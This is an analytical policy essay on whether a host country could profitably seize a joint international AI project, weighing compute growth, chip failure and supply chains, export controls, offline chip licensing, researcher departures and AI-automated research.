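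The Chinese company DeepSeek shows how much a developer can gain from better methods with little extra compute. In Epoch's data, its V3 model of December 2024 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 133. V3.2, released eleven months later, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 146. The 13-point gain took only about a quarter more training compute and was close to the frontier's pace.

The gain is weaker evidence against a threat to withhold chips than it seems. About half of it came within a month, when DeepSeek released R1, its first model in the reasoning style that OpenAI had introduced four months earlier. A host can make that switch only once. The FLOP figures also cover only the training of the models themselves, not the experiments that led to them. DeepSeek's chief executive said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The evidence suggests that withholding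 chips slows a capable developer but doesn't stop it, and that withholding methods as well would set it back considerably more.

For the patient host of the previous section, with 52% of the benefits, seizure is no longer worthwhile if the project loses half its value within 7.5 years. A host without new chips would fall five to seven months further behind the frontier each year. After 7.5 years it would be three to four and a half years behind, and its systems would very likely be worth less than half as much as the frontier's. For the very impatient host, the project would have to lose half its value within nine months. In that time the host would fall only four or five months behind, which probably isn't enough to halve the project's value.

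### Behind whom?

All of these rates apply only if somebody else keeps advancing. Epoch's index tracks companies that are racing each other, and a joint project like the one in MacAskill's plan or the MAGIC proposal might end that race. A host that seized such a project would lead the world with a frozen model until somebody else trained a better one.

In MacAskill's version, the nearest competitor would probably be China, unless it had joined. Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to the same Epoch AI headlines. A Chinese developer that started seven months behind and advanced at the frontier's present pace would pass a frozen model after seven months. If the host kept training with up-to-date methods but no new chips, and so fell behind that pace by five to seven months a year, it would stay ahead for 12 to 17 months. It could well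 stay ahead for longer, because a follower can copy what the leader has shown to work, and the Chinese developer would have less to copy as it caught up.

The partners could also overtake the seized system themselves, and how soon depends on what they have outside the host's territory. Under MacAskill's plan they would have half of the compute. If they also had a complete, usable copy of the weights, they could start level with the host the day after the seizure, with the advantage of a supply of new chips. If the members had divided the encrypted weights so that none could use them without the others, the partners would first need to train a new model. If all the project's data centres were in the host country, the partners would start with their researchers and whatever machines they could buy. Keeping a working copy of the project abroad therefore both reduces what the host can seize and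 gives the partners the means to overtake it.

Even a host with no competitor loses the better system that the joint project would have built. That loss would matter to a government that wants new medicines or faster economic growth, but not to one that wants to be stronger than other countries, as long as those countries made no progress either. The dependence argument is therefore weakest where the joint project is a monopoly and the host wants power over others.

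A short lead may also be all the host wants. Transformer argues that even a seven-month lead would give the US government and American companies time to strengthen their defences before the same abilities spread. That argument is about competition with China, but a host could apply the same reasoning to its former partners.

### How far the host can fall

A host that falls behind can download open-weight models. Epoch AI measured how far these trailed the best closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which no closed model was significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. This test favours open models, since one counts as matching closed models if it wins in at least 5% of resampled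 comparisons. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.

Other measurements fall in a similar range. DeepSeek puts its own V4 three to six months behind the leading models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157 on the ECI, between the leading scores in February (156) and March (159).

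The true lag is probably longer than Epoch AI's estimate of four months. Developers of open models seem to tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks, and companies with closed models do not always release their best systems. *How far behind are open models*, which compares public benchmarks with private ones, found that public scores understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would raise Epoch's estimate to nearly eight months. On a test that involves assembling IKEA furniture from pictures, Epoch's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months.

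Open models limit how much the partners can punish the host. If the host falls behind by five to seven months a year, then within about a year and a half the best model it can download will be as good as its own. After that it can switch to downloaded models and fall no further behind. But everyone else can download them too, so the host will have lost its exclusive advantage. GPT-5 led the index in August 2025, and by April 2026 anyone could download Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored slightly higher. A host that had seized GPT-5 and stopped updating it would have had about eight months before a model at least as good was available to everyone. Open models therefore weaken the deterrent for a host that mainly wants capable AI, but strengthen it for a host that wants AI nobody else has.

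Open-weight models limit how far the host can fall behind, but only while somebody keeps publishing strong ones and the host has enough working chips to run them. Many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so an American host would have to trust weights from Chinese companies. Those companies might stop publishing, or China might join the project and accept its limits on releasing weights.

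Even without open weights, the host could train its models on the answers of stronger ones, a technique called distillation. This requires access to the stronger model, which the company that runs it can cut off by closing the host's accounts, although it may find it hard to recognise customers who use intermediaries. The company can also restrict its most sensitive systems to customers it has vetted, as OpenAI has done with GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model.

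### Which tasks tolerate an older model

The loss of rank hardly matters for a lot of work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are open models catching up* that open models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can now do many of the coding and agentic tasks (multi-step jobs that a model carries out by itself) that took Anthropic past $65 billion in annualised revenue. A ministry that uses a model to translate documents or maintain old software will get the same service from it next year. Some developers deliberately build cheap models for such work. Meta's Muse Ember, at $0.10 per million input tokens, does repetitive tasks while a larger model plans, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

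An older model is worth less when its user competes with someone who has a newer one. PYMNTS names the trading firm Jump Trading and the hedge fund Balyasny among the users of Claude Fable 5.2, which had just taken first place on another widely used index. A trading model that is as good as it was last year can still lose money to a better one. The same is probably true of military planning and intelligence work, and of AI research if better models speed up the search for better methods.

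Cyber defence may be the most urgent case. In testing, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. A defender whose older model misses such flaws is in more danger once an attacker's newer model can find them, even though the defender's own system hasn't changed. Attackers would not need the best model. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated attack on a company network that the AI Security Institute estimated would take an expert 20 hours. Less than three months later, Kimi K3 came within two points of GPT-5.5 on the ECI, though the index measures general capability and may not track hacking skill.

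The host would still get some protection from security fixes made by others. When the makers of a widely used browser fix a flaw, every user can install the fix, including a government that has just seized an AI project. But nobody outside would fix flaws in the host's own military and government software. If the partners or another rival had the newer model, the host would have to find those flaws with the older one.

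## Chips: how long a seized data centre lasts and who could resupply it

The estimates of how fast a host would fall behind without new chips assumed that its existing chips would keep working. Most of them would, though some would fail each year. Records from large clusters suggest that this loss is slow, at least compared with the growth of computing capacity elsewhere.

### Interruptions and dead chips

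In a training run, thousands of accelerators work in step, so one faulty part can stop them all until the run restarts from its last saved copy. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's run on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs stopped 466 times in 54 days, with 47 of those stops planned. Meta attributed about 78% of the 419 unplanned stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, including 58.7% to GPU problems.

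If every GPU problem had destroyed a GPU, Meta would have been losing about 10% of its GPUs a year. But staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the period, because software handled the rest automatically.

Newer records support the same conclusion. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers two Meta clusters with older A100 chips over 11 months. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) covers 504 of Nvidia's newer B200s over 55 days. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Dividing the failures by the number of servers, which usually hold eight accelerators each, makes the figures comparable.

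| Cluster | Accelerators | Failures per 1,000 servers a day |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 run | 16,384 H100s | 3.8 |
| Meta's first research cluster | about 16,000 A100s | 6.5 |
| Meta's second research cluster | about 8,000 A100s | 2.3 |
| Lablup | 504 B200s | 4.9 |
| Meta's newer run | about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 |

The counts are only roughly comparable, since Lablup included servers that had merely slowed down and the Llama 3 figure includes software faults. Meta replaced GPUs about three times as often in its first research cluster as in its second, possibly because it ran the first cluster's chips harder. A host worried about wear could run its chips more gently, but would lose some output.

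Many faults can be cleared without a new part. Nvidia's driver gave an error code for 10 of Lablup's 17 failures, and the prescribed remedy for each of those 10 was to reset the chip, reboot the server or restart the program. But *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and that many of the failures required repair by the vendor.

At the same failure rate per GPU, larger clusters lose more training time. Salpekar and colleagues expect a cluster of 100,000 GPUs to have a failure every 18 minutes. If the whole cluster takes 10 minutes to restart after each one, it trains for only 44% of the time. Their method restarts only the group of machines with the fault while the others keep training, which raises the share of time spent training to 80%. A host would keep such software if the project had installed it before the seizure.

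### Memory, networking and firmware

Memory is the largest cause of interruptions in Meta's newer run, at 22.9%. Faulty computing circuits, previously the largest cause, have fallen to 7.4%. In contrast, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, found that memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU hardware on Delta, a 1,168-GPU system at the University of Illinois. The type of chip may explain part of the difference, because most of Delta's GPUs were of the A100's generation, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that the H100 has memory errors 3.2 times as often as the A100.

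Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers build into the same package as the processor. The chip can replace a faulty memory row with a spare, but when the spare rows run out, a technician has to replace the whole accelerator.

Network failures are also frequent across a large cluster, although each part rarely fails. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure within half an hour even if each link between a server and its switch lasted five years on average. At Alibaba, 0.057% of such links fail in a month, or about 0.7% a year. A modest store of cables and network cards would therefore last the host a long time.

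Firmware, the built-in software that controls a component, is a less obvious dependency. Kokolis and colleagues traced one series of GPU failures to a mistake in Nvidia's code, which a driver patch fixed. Salpekar and colleagues found that a firmware bug had stopped some storage drives from accepting new data. An American host could still get fixes from Nvidia, though perhaps not from a Korean maker of drives or memory. It could also keep using versions that worked, to avoid the bugs that some updates introduce.

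### How much of the cluster remains

In CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025), the computer scientist David Bader says that about 9% of GPUs fail in a year. That may be too high, since it is close to the 10% you get by counting every GPU problem in the Llama 3 run as a dead chip.

The longest record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran 18,688 GPUs for nearly seven years until 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes an average life of 2.8 years and a failure rate of about 0.3 a year from this record. *SSH-Net* (2026) uses a cleaned version of the same data, in which 4,220 of 19,319 GPUs, including replacements, failed in at least one of the two main ways. That is 22% over the machine's life, or roughly 3% a year. This lower figure counts as survivors the many chips that the operators replaced early. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan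 Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) reports three rounds of rework, two of them on the mechanical assembly.

Cooling made a large difference to how long chips lasted on Titan. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* points out that over 95% of the chips at the bottom of the cabinets, where the cold air came in, survived for three years. It also traces the popular claim that AI chips last "three years at the most" to an anonymous source in a social media post. For *DumpsterCluster* (2026), Cao, Guo and colleagues bought 128 second-hand V100s in 2024, six years after Nvidia released that chip, and ran them as a cluster for a year. They had tested the chips beforehand and thrown out the weak ones.

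The next table shows the share of accelerators still working at three failure rates. The rows with repair assume that technicians return half of the failed chips to service.

| Failures per year | Repair | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | none | 97% | 91% | 86% |
| 9% | none | 91% | 75% | 62% |
| 9% | half | 96% | 87% | 79% |
| 26% (*GATE*'s rate of 0.3) | none | 74% | 41% | 22% |
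| 26% | half | 86% | 64% | 47% |

Technicians would also have to move chips between servers. If 9% of accelerators failed each year and none were swapped, only 47% of servers would still have all eight working after one year, and 10% after three. The host could get most of the surviving chips back into complete machines by combining parts from damaged servers.

Spare hardware delays the loss of computing capacity. Lablup kept 3 of its 63 servers in reserve, and Cao and colleagues kept 10% more GPUs than they needed. Cui and colleagues estimate that large jobs need 5 to 20% spare capacity. With 10% spares and a 9% annual failure rate, a host could keep the cluster at full size for about a year without repairing anything. A host that planned a seizure could order more spares first, but an unusually large order might warn the partners.

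For the patient host with 52% of the benefits, seizure is no longer worthwhile if the project loses about 9% of its value a year. Unrepaired wear at Bader's rate would only just cause that much loss, and repair would bring the loss well below it. Most of the deterrent therefore has to come from the host's inability to expand its computing capacity. After three years the host would have 75% of its chips, while the world's AI computing capacity would have grown 36-fold if it kept to its recent pace of 3.3 times a year.

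### Obsolete for whom?

Companies often replace accelerators that still work. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spread the cost over roughly five or six years, which one critic considers much too long. According to the National Law Review, the investor Michael Burry puts the economic life at two to three years, while Nvidia puts it at four to six. Amazon shortened its estimate of how long some servers last in 2025, while Meta lengthened its own estimate.

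The dispute matters less for a host that cannot buy new chips. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that an H100 stops being worth running once its electricity and cooling cost more than the market pays for its output. Newer chips make this happen sooner because they do more work for the same power. Goedecke cites a comparison in which Nvidia's B100 draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times as much work. A company short of electricity would throw the A100 out, but a government that has no B100 to replace it and values the output for military reasons would keep it.

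Old chips remain useful, particularly for running models. The price of a V100 fell from $10,000 to about $60, yet Cao and colleagues used V100s to run a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama at a competitive speed. The main cost was electricity, since old chips use far more of it per word produced.

Training the best models is more demanding. Epoch AI measured the time from each chip design's release to the last time it was used to train a model among the ten largest by compute. For the V100 and later designs, the median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. If the project's chips were a year old when the host seized them, the host might have about three years before chips of that design dropped out of the largest training runs. This estimate covers only the type of chip, and a cluster of fixed size could become too small for a frontier run well before then.

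### Who makes an accelerator

The host would need new accelerators to enlarge its cluster, and no country makes one entirely by itself. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, argues that control of such bottlenecks can give a state power that does not come from military strength. How much power it gives over a host depends on which production steps the host already controls.

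The times in this table are rough estimates, based mostly on how long established companies took. They assume the newcomer has plenty of money and can buy everything it needs from the other steps.

| Step | Leading company and state | What the US has | Time for a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, US | the leader | 2 to 4 years |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence, US | the leaders | 10 years or more |
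| Lithography machines | ASML, Netherlands | parts, including the light source | 10 to 15 years |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Taiwan | Intel's plants and TSMC's in Arizona | 5 years or more |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, South Korea | Micron, with most production in Asia | 3 to 5 years for an existing memory maker |
| Packaging | TSMC, Taiwan | Amkor, with a plant under construction in Arizona | 2 to 4 years |

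Designing a chip can be quick. Google designed its first AI chip and put it to work in about 15 months, though matching Nvidia's software takes much longer. Engineers also need design software, because they cannot lay out billions of transistors by hand. That software is harder to develop, because the existing programs build on decades of work with chip factories.

Lithography is the slowest step to develop. ASML, the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, shipped its first prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began mass production with EUV around 2019. In 2025 Chinese engineers, including some who had worked for ASML, reportedly finished a prototype of their own that had not yet produced a working chip. Fabrication plants also take years to build. Even TSMC, the leading manufacturer, needed about four years to go from announcing its Arizona plant in 2020 to volume production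 there in late 2024. Chips made in Arizona have had to go to Taiwan for packaging, which joins the processor to its memory.

The US already has the two steps at the top of the table, so its partners could not stop it from designing accelerators. It also has domestic factories with EUV machines. If the Dutch government stopped further deliveries, those machines would keep printing chips, and the effect would appear over several years as parts wore out and planned factories stood empty. Like the data centre, the factories could run for a time on installed equipment but would need continuing supply, in this case spare parts and service engineers from ASML.

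South Korea could act faster. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which every leading accelerator needs. If they stopped selling to American chip companies, stocks would run out within months and many new accelerators would go unfinished. Micron could fill part of the gap, but mostly from factories in Asia. Germany and Japan have narrower leverage, Germany through the mirrors inside EUV machines and Japan through the light-sensitive chemicals that coat the silicon.

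The partners' weakest point is Taiwan, which fabricates and packages the chips and is not a founding member in MacAskill's plan. If TSMC kept supplying chips to the US, a Dutch embargo would take years to hurt the US. There are also many suppliers, and they might not act together.

An American host could also enlarge the project by requisitioning chips from American cloud providers, which own the largest fleets of accelerators in the world, many of them in the US. That would be expensive and unpopular, but no partner could prevent it. Singapore, the neutral host in the MAGIC proposal, has no such fleets and no leading company at any of the six steps, so losing access to imported accelerators would cut it off almost completely.

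Either host might also buy second-hand chips. Cao and colleagues note that Nvidia shipped more than 3 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, and that owners typically retire them after about three years. The sellers are scattered and hard to police. Retired chips would help the host serve users but would be less useful for a frontier training run.

### The export controls on China

The closest test of chip denial is the American campaign to keep advanced accelerators from China. The US first restricted sales of the A100 and H100 in October 2022. Nvidia then sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, until the US restricted that too in October 2023. In December 2024 the US also restricted high-bandwidth memory. US policy on weaker chips has since changed more than once, and Beijing has discouraged or banned purchases of some American chips.

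Chinese developers remained close behind, up to Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about two months on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to satisfy the export rules at the time. It is hard to tell how much of the compute for later models came from old American chips and how much from Chinese production, smuggling or rented machines abroad.

Chinese chips can train large models, as Huawei showed in 2025 when it trained one with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 of its own Ascend accelerators. Supply is the larger difficulty. China's main advanced chipmaker, SMIC, has no EUV machines and must expose each wafer repeatedly with older ones, which costs more and spoils more chips. Huawei also appears to have obtained many of its processors from TSMC through an intermediary, before TSMC stopped the deliveries in 2024. According to an assessment quoted by Fortune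 (2025), China's chip supply is several generations behind America's in quality and several times smaller, and a black market fills part of the gap.

Chips do get smuggled, but individual cases are small compared with a frontier cluster. In December 2025 American prosecutors said they had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At the H100's 2024 list price of about $32,000, that would be roughly 5,000 chips. Meta's newer training run used more than six times as many.

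Renting may matter more. Export controls mostly govern where a chip goes, so a Chinese company can often lawfully use Nvidia chips in somebody else's data centre. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has done so in Malaysia. But a government that controls the data centre can end the rental at once.

Critics argue that the controls failed and gave Chinese chipmakers a protected home market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made this argument and has a commercial interest in it. The argument fits the prediction by Flynn and colleagues that exposure to a foreign supplier encourages domestic substitutes. Defenders reply that China's best-known successes depended on American chips, and point to the roughly tenfold American advantage in compute.

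The two sides partly measure different things. The critics look at the capability of the best Chinese models, which a clever developer can raise with better methods. The defenders look at the total amount of computing, which also determines how many users a country can serve and how many experiments it can run. Both measures reflect a partial ban that China had years of warning about. The record is good evidence that a leaky embargo sets a capable developer back several months, but poor evidence about a complete embargo, which could set one back much further.

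An American host would be harder to cut off from chips than China, because it would start with Nvidia and advanced factories at home. But unlike China, it would be trying to lead, which takes far more chips than following. Belfield's training run for 2030 needs tens of millions of H100-class chips, too many to smuggle. The host could not easily rent them either, since the largest foreign data centres might well belong to the partners whose joint project it had just seized.

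### Chips that need a licence to keep running

A seized accelerator adds to the host's stock of chips because it works without anyone's permission. Researchers have proposed changing that through offline licensing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation. Once the chip has used this allowance, it shuts down or slows down until its operator obtains another licence. Operators could request one digitally or through human intermediaries. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls offline licensing a "pause button" because an authority could halt large training runs even after the chips were in place.

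*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) sets out the most detailed plan. Under this plan, when a chip starts, it first verifies that its firmware is genuine. It then looks in its memory for a valid, unused licence signed with a regulator's secret cryptographic key. The chip can check this signature but cannot forge it. It counts its clock cycles to measure the work it has done, and halts when the count exceeds the allowance. Most chips contain several clocks, so comparing them could reveal tampering.

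The break-even calculation can show how short the licences would have to be. Suppose that the host gets the project's whole output until the licences run out after T years, and nothing after that. With its share s and discount rate r, seizure does not pay if

T < −ln(1 − s) / r

For the patient host with 52% of the benefits, the limit on licence length is about seven years, so a yearly licence would be more than short enough. For the very impatient host (r = 1.0), the limit is about nine months. The small host with a 20% share and r = 0.10 would need licences shorter than about two years and three months. These limits are lower if the host has an urgent use for the seized system, because even a three-month licence leaves it three months with every chip running.

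Little of this exists yet. The firmware design is meant to be deployed within a year, ideally through an update to chips already sold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* expects instead that manufacturers would have to build the feature into future chips, probably under a law or treaty. Intel has set a commercial precedent by selling server processors with extra functions that customers unlock by buying a licence. The Chip Security Act, a 2025 bill in the US Congress, would require exported chips to verify their location, which is a much weaker measure. Nvidia publicly rejected kill switches that year, after Chinese regulators questioned it about possible back doors in its chips.

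The greatest doubt in this case is who controls the firmware. A chip accepts new firmware signed by its manufacturer, and Nvidia is an American company. After a seizure, the US government could order Nvidia to sign a version without the licence check, and every accelerator in the building would install it. The partners could try to put the check in a component they make themselves, such as the memory, but this would require a new design and American consent.

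Even without Nvidia's help, the host could work on the chips for as long as it liked. Its engineers could look for a flaw in the firmware, which would probably let them unlock every chip of that type, or they could tamper with the circuits, which they would have to do on each of thousands of chips. Belfield suggests that inspectors check for such tampering, but a host that had seized the site would turn them away. The host could also collect licences in advance, because the firmware would ideally let a chip store several so that a late renewal does not interrupt work. Each stored licence lengthens T.

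Short licences create a risk for the cooperating members too. A stolen signing key could defeat the lock, and an attack that disabled the renewal office could stop the whole project. Members might therefore prefer long licences, which deter seizure less. The scheme looks more promising for a host like Singapore, where the chips, firmware and keys would all come from abroad.

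## Researchers: who would leave and who could replace them

A host that kept all of a joint project's chips would still need researchers who know how to use them. Those researchers can refuse to work for the host and take their knowledge to a rival. How much their departure would hurt the host depends on who leaves and, increasingly, on how much of their work AI systems can do.

### What researchers and engineers do

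OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a scheme by Epoch AI to divide AI research into six kinds of work: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, writing code and assembling data, running the training, analysing the results, and sharing the findings with colleagues. OpenAI adds that a failure at any step can hold up all the others.

The researchers who decide which ideas to pursue are the hardest to replace. A developer always has more ideas than it has chips to test them, so someone has to judge which gains from small experiments will hold in a model a thousand times larger. A bad choice before a frontier training run can waste months.

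Diagnosing faults takes a different skill. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. The cause was one obscure debugging setting, which would normally have taken two to three days of work to find. Such faults would keep occurring in a seized project, perhaps after the person who knew the system best had left.

Running a large cluster day to day takes fewer people than one might expect, since Meta's staff had to make significant interventions only three times during 54 days of Llama 3's training. Losing engineers would hurt the host more when it tried to build a larger cluster or train a new kind of model.

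### How many people matter, and where they come from

The paper on DeepSeek's V3 model lists about 200 contributors, including data annotators and business staff. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model. A few hundred people can therefore build a frontier model, and the number who make the main technical decisions is probably in the dozens.

The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS 2022, a leading AI conference, and used their first degrees as a sign of where they came from. About 47% had earned that degree in China and 18% in the US. Many had then moved, and 42% worked in the US, compared with 28% in China. Among those at American institutions, 38% had a first degree from China and 37% had one from the US.

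Only a quarter of the researchers at American institutions came from outside the US and China, and that quarter includes people from India and other countries that are not part of the project MacAskill proposes. The project's eight other founders therefore supply well under a quarter of the researchers. If only those people left, the US would keep far more than 52% of the project's skill, the level above which Eaton and Gersovitz's one-period model predicts that it would gain by seizing the project.

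The count is an imperfect guide because it covers conference authors rather than frontier staff, and because the country where someone took a first degree may not be their country of citizenship. The partners also have one large concentration of talent in Google DeepMind, which is American-owned but has its headquarters in London. If the project used DeepMind as a contractor and left its researchers in London, the host could not seize them.

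### Recall, resignation and slower work

A partner government could order its citizens to stop working for the host. The US did something similar in October 2022, when it barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers within days. But people can change nationality. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, later gave up his US citizenship and became a Chinese citizen.

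Others might resign without being told to. Forethought expects foreign researchers to grow nervous about helping to develop AGI if that would leave the US completely dominant. It also thinks that some of the best American researchers might be reluctant to work for a government project, and that making the project international would help recruit them. A seizure would remove that attraction, so the host could lose its own citizens too. For the US, this is a greater danger than a recall by the partners, because it would affect a much larger share of the staff.

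Some researchers would stay but work less well. This is hard for a manager to detect because most experiments fail anyway, and a researcher who withholds a good idea looks much like one who has none.

### How a host can keep people

The easiest way for the host to keep researchers is to pay them more. According to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Meta offered some of his researchers signing bonuses of $100 million in 2025. A government that had just taken over a project worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay a few dozen people that much. It could also offer them and their families citizenship, which would protect them from a recall.

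A host could forbid people to leave. China has gone furthest in restricting its own citizens' travel. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report from May 2026, describes rules under which certain founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval to travel abroad. Officials choose them by their importance to the country, regardless of rank. In September, the authorities began telling some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also need approval, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on anonymous sources, but China has also openly adopted rules that allow exit bans. These rules, in force since 15 September, apply to people deemed to endanger industrial or technological security,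 according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

The Chinese limits show that a state can make it very difficult for researchers to leave as a group by watching a short list of people. Controls on relatives also make it harder for researchers to use an ordinary trip to leave for good. However, The Straits Times notes that the limits may make it harder for Chinese companies to recruit and could push ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers. If a host were known to be preparing such rules, researchers might leave before the rules took effect.

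Holding foreigners is also much more provocative than holding one's own citizens, and it may not secure their work. In 1950 the US stopped Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, from going home because of what he knew. He taught and wrote there until 1955 but had no security clearance, so the American military got nothing from him. The US then let him go, and he later led China's missile programme.

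The host could use secrecy law to restrict what researchers do after they leave. US law treats information about nuclear weapons design as classified from the moment anyone produces it, and a similar law for AI could make it a crime for a former employee to use the project's methods elsewhere. Such a law would restrain Americans more effectively than Dutch or Korean researchers who were already at home. But if the US required security clearances for the seized project, it would lose many foreign researchers who had been willing to stay, unless the joint project had already excluded them.

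### When AI staff have left together

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By Monday, more than 500 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, and the number soon passed 700, over nine in ten of the staff. Late on Tuesday, the board agreed to take Altman back.

The threat worked partly because the staff had somewhere to go. Microsoft said it had jobs for all of them, and it already had the chips and the right to use OpenAI's technology. The employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. And the board, unlike a host government, could not stop them from leaving the country. Partners who wanted a similar walkout after a seizure would need a standing offer of jobs, a data centre outside the host country and preferably a usable copy of the weights. Even then, the letter shows only that almost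 everyone would sign a threat, since nobody had to carry it out.

In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of the three founders and most of the roughly 70 employees of Inflection, an American AI company. It also paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection kept its model weights but stopped competing at the frontier and turned to products for businesses. This is the clearest case of a developer that kept its models but lost most of its staff. Inflection did not recover its position, though a richer owner might have rebuilt the team.

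Smaller departures have done far less damage. About a dozen people left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 to start Anthropic, including OpenAI's head of research, Dario Amodei. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022 without them. Anthropic released its own model, Claude, in March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. So a small group with money and chips can rebuild its capability elsewhere in about two years, while the organisation it left continues its work.

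A single resignation matters even less. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* mentions the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee who accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". It got a lot of attention, and Anthropic published its latest figures on automated research the following week.

### A host with its own talent and a host without

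Losing the eight partners' citizens would probably hurt the US less than the threatened walkout of 2023 would have hurt OpenAI. American universities and companies could supply replacements, although finding some specialists might take a year or more. The US would be in serious trouble only if its own researchers refused to cooperate.

Singapore, the neutral host in the MAGIC proposal, would depend on foreigners for most of the project's senior staff. After a seizure, their governments could call them home, and Singapore has few people to replace them. It could try to hold them, but detaining hundreds of foreign scientists would badly damage a small trading state's economy. Home governments can also put pressure on staff who visit. Meta bought Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, for $2 billion. The Straits Times cites a report that Beijing barred two Manus co-founders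 from leaving China while it investigated the sale, which it later told Meta to unwind.

A large country can train its own researchers. The Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's main papers had trained and worked only in China. But China had spent decades building its universities. A small host could not do this between a seizure and the next training run, so it would look for a quicker substitute.

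### AI systems that do AI research

The seized system might do the staff's work itself, which is the strongest challenge to the partners' leverage over staff. In September 2026, both leading American developers published measurements of AI doing this kind of work.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from AL0, where people do everything, to AL5, where AI does everything. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 performs large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work in August was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5.

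Anthropic derived these figures from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that developers have no standard way to measure automation and that letting AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern", a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its agents now work 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work researchers hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Over the past six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four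 to eight hours. High-level planning was only a tiny part of the agents' output.

These systems are already very good where success is easy to measure. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

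Judgement is improving more slowly. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher was about to take a wrong turn and asked its models for a better next step. Its best model beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, as judged by another copy of Claude. In 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. A host that had lost its best researchers would have fewer of these strong choices, which the models could rarely improve on.

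### Independent tests

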